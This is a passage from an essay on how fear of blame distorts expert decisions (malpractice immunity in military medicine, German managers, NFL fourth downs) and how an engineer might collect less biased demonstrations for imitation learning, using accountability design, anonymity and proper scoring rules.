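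Immunity may sometimes increase treatment. In a companion study of childbirth, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found suggestive evidence that it increased caesarean sections, again without measurable harm. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* similarly reports that US states with more pressure from lawsuits had less surgery for torn shoulder tendons and broken upper arms. This is probably because an operation can injure the patient, whereas few people sue over an unnecessary scan. Fear of blame can therefore make doctors do more in some situations and less in others, so an engineer who corrected for it by making a medical policy do less of everything would make some decisions worse.

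### What a policy would learn from shielded doctors

Frakes and Gruber didn't train a policy, so the following is an inference about what one would learn from these records. Suppose that doctors who fear lawsuits order a scan for 55% of patients with some complaint, and that immunity cuts this by the study's 22%, to 43%. A policy that clones either group and samples its actions would reproduce that group's rate. A policy that always takes the most likely action would scan every patient if trained on doctors without immunity, and no patients if trained on doctors with it. If the doctors without immunity instead scanned 90% of patients, those with immunity would scan 70%, and always taking the most likely action would lead both policies to scan every patient.

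Training on both kinds of record together would give a policy somewhere between the behaviors they show. An engineer could instead include whether the patient can sue as an input, then set that input to "no" for every patient when running the policy. But only service members lack the right to sue, so the model could also treat its absence as a sign of youth and fitness. Records of service members in civilian hospitals, who are similar people but can sue, would help the model distinguish the effect of the right to sue from the effects of youth and fitness.

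Comparing doctors with and without legal protection is better than comparing coaches with secure and insecure jobs, because a legal rule, rather than skill, decides which doctors are protected. But this comparison also lacks a baseline known to be unbiased. Military doctors still have superiors, colleagues and a reputation to consider, so fear may also affect the choices they make when protected.

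New records may also differ from the old ones. The ban on suits comes from a 1950 Supreme Court ruling and was still in force in August 2026, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), which criticizes the ban. But Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* describes a law that now lets the Defense Secretary pay service members' claims without a lawsuit. Doctors who expect such claims may feel less protected than the ones Frakes and Gruber studied.

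### Where experts protect themselves most

Lawsuits are a special case, and removing them would change little for an office manager. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if the manager chose an option that protected himself over the one that was best for the organisation. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said at least half were defensive.

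Artinger and colleagues compare this with a finding that 93% of US doctors practise defensively. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* gives the same figure for high-risk specialists in Pennsylvania, so 93% is probably too high for doctors in general. The managers' figures may be too low, because participation was voluntary and the invitation was passed down through senior managers, who could withhold it if they expected embarrassing answers.

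Of the examples managers gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% involved giving in to pressure from above. One manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although he was fairly sure the external candidate was better. A policy trained on that hiring record would learn to favour internal candidates. Yet the manager could name the better choice when someone asked him in confidence. For each decision, an engineer could therefore record both what the manager did and what he thought was best for the organisation.

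Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that treat failure as something to learn from. This is only a correlation, and a team might also blame people less because its members make better decisions. A later experiment with 315 managers, reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), provides stronger evidence because it varied the working conditions in a written scenario. Managers made more defensive choices when the team made it unsafe to admit mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity (roughly, openness and consistency). An authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. Artinger and colleagues estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue, which they describe as a first estimate.

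### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

An employer can reduce blame by judging experts on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out. Researchers call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability. Under process accountability, a coach can fail on fourth down without damaging his career if he had good reasons for trying. In the blame model, this lowers c and leaves the gain from going for it unchanged. Artinger and colleagues recommend process accountability, arguing that managers can't control results.

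Making people explain themselves doesn't reliably improve their judgement, however. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and asked when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse. The effect depends partly on whether people know what their audience wants to hear. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 study by Tetlock in which people who had to justify their opinions to someone with known political views moved towards those views. People who didn't know the other person's views kept their own positions and thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections. People who have to account for a decision that has already gone badly tend to defend it.

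An engineer who wants reasons from coaches should therefore tell them about the review before they decide, without telling them the reviewers' opinions. If the coaches know that the reviewers like punts, the review will probably lead them to make better arguments for punting.

Experiments comparing the two kinds of accountability have had conflicting results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks, where each clue adds separately to the answer, but not in tasks where the clues have to be combined. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, repeated part of de Langhe and colleagues' work and found a much weaker effect in the same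 direction. In tasks where people had to combine past information with new feedback, outcome accountability did slightly better. Across his experiments, Sluga judged the differences to be small, variable and as likely to favour one kind as the other.

The largest of these experiments also supports judging people on outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on accuracy, process or both. Process scores depended partly on effort, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning.

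Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each group and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the group judged on process scored 0.330, and the group judged on both scored 0.297. However, judging people on process led them to write explanations that helped others more.

Accuracy was a fair standard in the tournament because forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. An employer in football has much less evidence, since NFL teams averaged about 24 fourth-down attempts each in 2024. If a coach's true success rate is 64%, his rate over 24 attempts will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Judging him on a season's results is better than judging him on one failure, but it still punishes him for a good deal of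 bad luck.

The more serious danger for a learner is that process accountability can enforce the bias it was meant to remove. Chang and colleagues point out that people who are judged on their process tend to follow standard practice, because they can then say they did everything expected of them. On fourth down, standard practice was to kick, so a panel of cautious coaches would be as bad at judging reasoning as at supplying the answers to golden questions.

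### Timing, anonymity and advice

A reviewer who knows that an attempt failed will tend to think worse of the decision, as Baron and Hershey's students did with the surgeon. The simplest protection is to record the expert's choice and reasons, and the reviewer's verdict, before anyone knows the result. On fourth down, the choice is always on record before the play, but the record lacks the coach's reasoning and an assessment from someone who hasn't seen what happened next. The coach will also keep punting unless he believes that the early assessment counts for more than Monday's headlines.

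Anonymity prevents people from being punished for a choice, because nobody can connect it with the person who made it. A head coach's decisions during a game are public, but he could answer anonymously about recorded situations, as could doctors or the people who rate chatbots. The German managers admitted to defensive decisions in a survey that promised confidentiality, which shows that people will disclose such decisions under those conditions. It doesn't show how much the promise helped, because no second group answered under their own names.

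The drawback of anonymity is that experts can't build a reputation through careful work. One possible compromise comes from the forecasting tournament, where Chang and colleagues removed names and probability estimates from the written explanations before raters judged them, but each forecaster still received a personal score. An engineer could likewise give each coach a private score that owners and reporters can't see. All the explanations in the tournament were anonymous, so we can't tell from the experiment what difference anonymity made.

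An engineer could also ask the expert what he would advise a colleague to do. In the blame model, the colleague would be blamed for a failed attempt, so the adviser can focus on winning. A coach who treats that blame as a loss of 8 points would punt in the running example but might tell another coach to go for it. If he did, the difference would suggest that he punts to avoid blame, since his advice and his own choice rest on the same beliefs about the odds.

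This reasoning is an inference from the model, and it has two weak points. A considerate adviser may take the colleague's career into account and recommend the punt, and an adviser with nothing at stake may recommend a gamble too lightly. Asking, for instance, which choice is most likely to win the game, instead of which choice the colleague should make, could reduce the first problem.

### Paying for honest probabilities

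All of these methods still require the expert to choose. Asking him for the probability that an attempt will succeed gives the learner more information. If a coach estimates a 64% chance of success and punts anyway, the learner can tell that he isn't underrating his team's chances, which it couldn't tell from the punt alone.

The coach needs a reason to answer truthfully, and a scoring rule can provide one. Chang and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125, and lower is better. If someone believes that the true probability is p and reports q, the score he should expect is

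2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what he reports, and the first is smallest when q equals p. He therefore gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting exactly what he believes, which makes the rule "strictly proper". In the running example, a coach who believes the probability is 64% can expect a score of 0.46 if he reports 64%, and 0.58 if he reports 40% to make a punt look reasonable.

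A scoring rule encourages honesty only if the expert doesn't gain more by lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point the coach takes off his estimate makes a punt easier to defend, which is worth 0.004 points of Brier score to him. His best report is 54% instead of 64%. If the score mattered ten times as much to him, his best report would be 63%. Even 54% is well above the 40% needed to break even, so a learner that used the estimate would go for it where the coach might punt. A moderately distorted probability can still lead to the right decision, because it shows how far the expert was from changing his mind.

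Punts also make some estimates impossible to score. If a coach says 30% and then punts, nobody learns whether the play would have worked, so a low estimate becomes a safe excuse for punting. The engineer could instead ask about third downs, when teams run a play anyway. Or he could ask assistant coaches, who don't make the final decision, but their estimates would still go unscored whenever the head coach punted.

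The tournament offers some evidence that being scored makes people more accurate. On a separate platform, forecasters who received no feedback or accountability had an average error of 0.411, against 0.282 for those judged on accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups weren't well matched. Only accountable forecasters had received training, but training probably doesn't explain the difference, because accountable forecasters without it did as well as those with it.

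### When less blame means less care

That result supports the objection that shielding experts from blame can also make them less careful. The military study eases this worry only for lawsuits, because its doctors kept their other reasons to do good work. An engineer who recruits anonymous, unscored experts removes those reasons along with the harmful ones, which may replace the shared bias with careless answers. Careless errors are more likely to average out than a shared bias, but they make the data less informative.

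Hypothetical choices may also be unreliable, because a coach answering questions in an office risks nothing and may imagine himself bolder than he is. That isn't necessarily a problem for a learner, since the engineer wants to remove the pressure of the real situation. It becomes one if the coach also leaves out things he would notice on the field, such as a tired defence. Sluga tested professional loan officers on pairs of fictional companies and assigned them to high or low accountability. He found no clear difference in their decisions, but the sample was small and the accountability was itself hypothetical. Artinger and colleagues' experiment did find an effect with written scenarios, so imagined pressure can change at least some answers.

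Sluga also suggests that his loan officers may have internalised accountability, so that changing the immediate situation made little difference. This is the hardest objection, because an expert trained under the old incentives may keep the habit after the threat has gone. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% said they order scans solely for defensive reasons, and the paper argues that such scans are becoming part of the standard examination. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* describes a habit so ingrained that it becomes unconscious. A doctor with that habit would scan a patient who can't sue, and would sincerely advise a colleague to do the same.

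Frakes and Gruber's appendix provides a partial test. Among patients with urgent conditions, immunity from lawsuits reduced treatment intensity by about 3.4%, and the reduction was still about 2.4% when they compared patients of the same doctor. Doctors were therefore adjusting to whether each patient could sue, which a fixed habit can't explain. But any defensive habit that a doctor applies equally to all patients cancels out of this comparison, so the records can't show how much of it remained. Measuring that would require doctors who had trained and worked where patients never sue.
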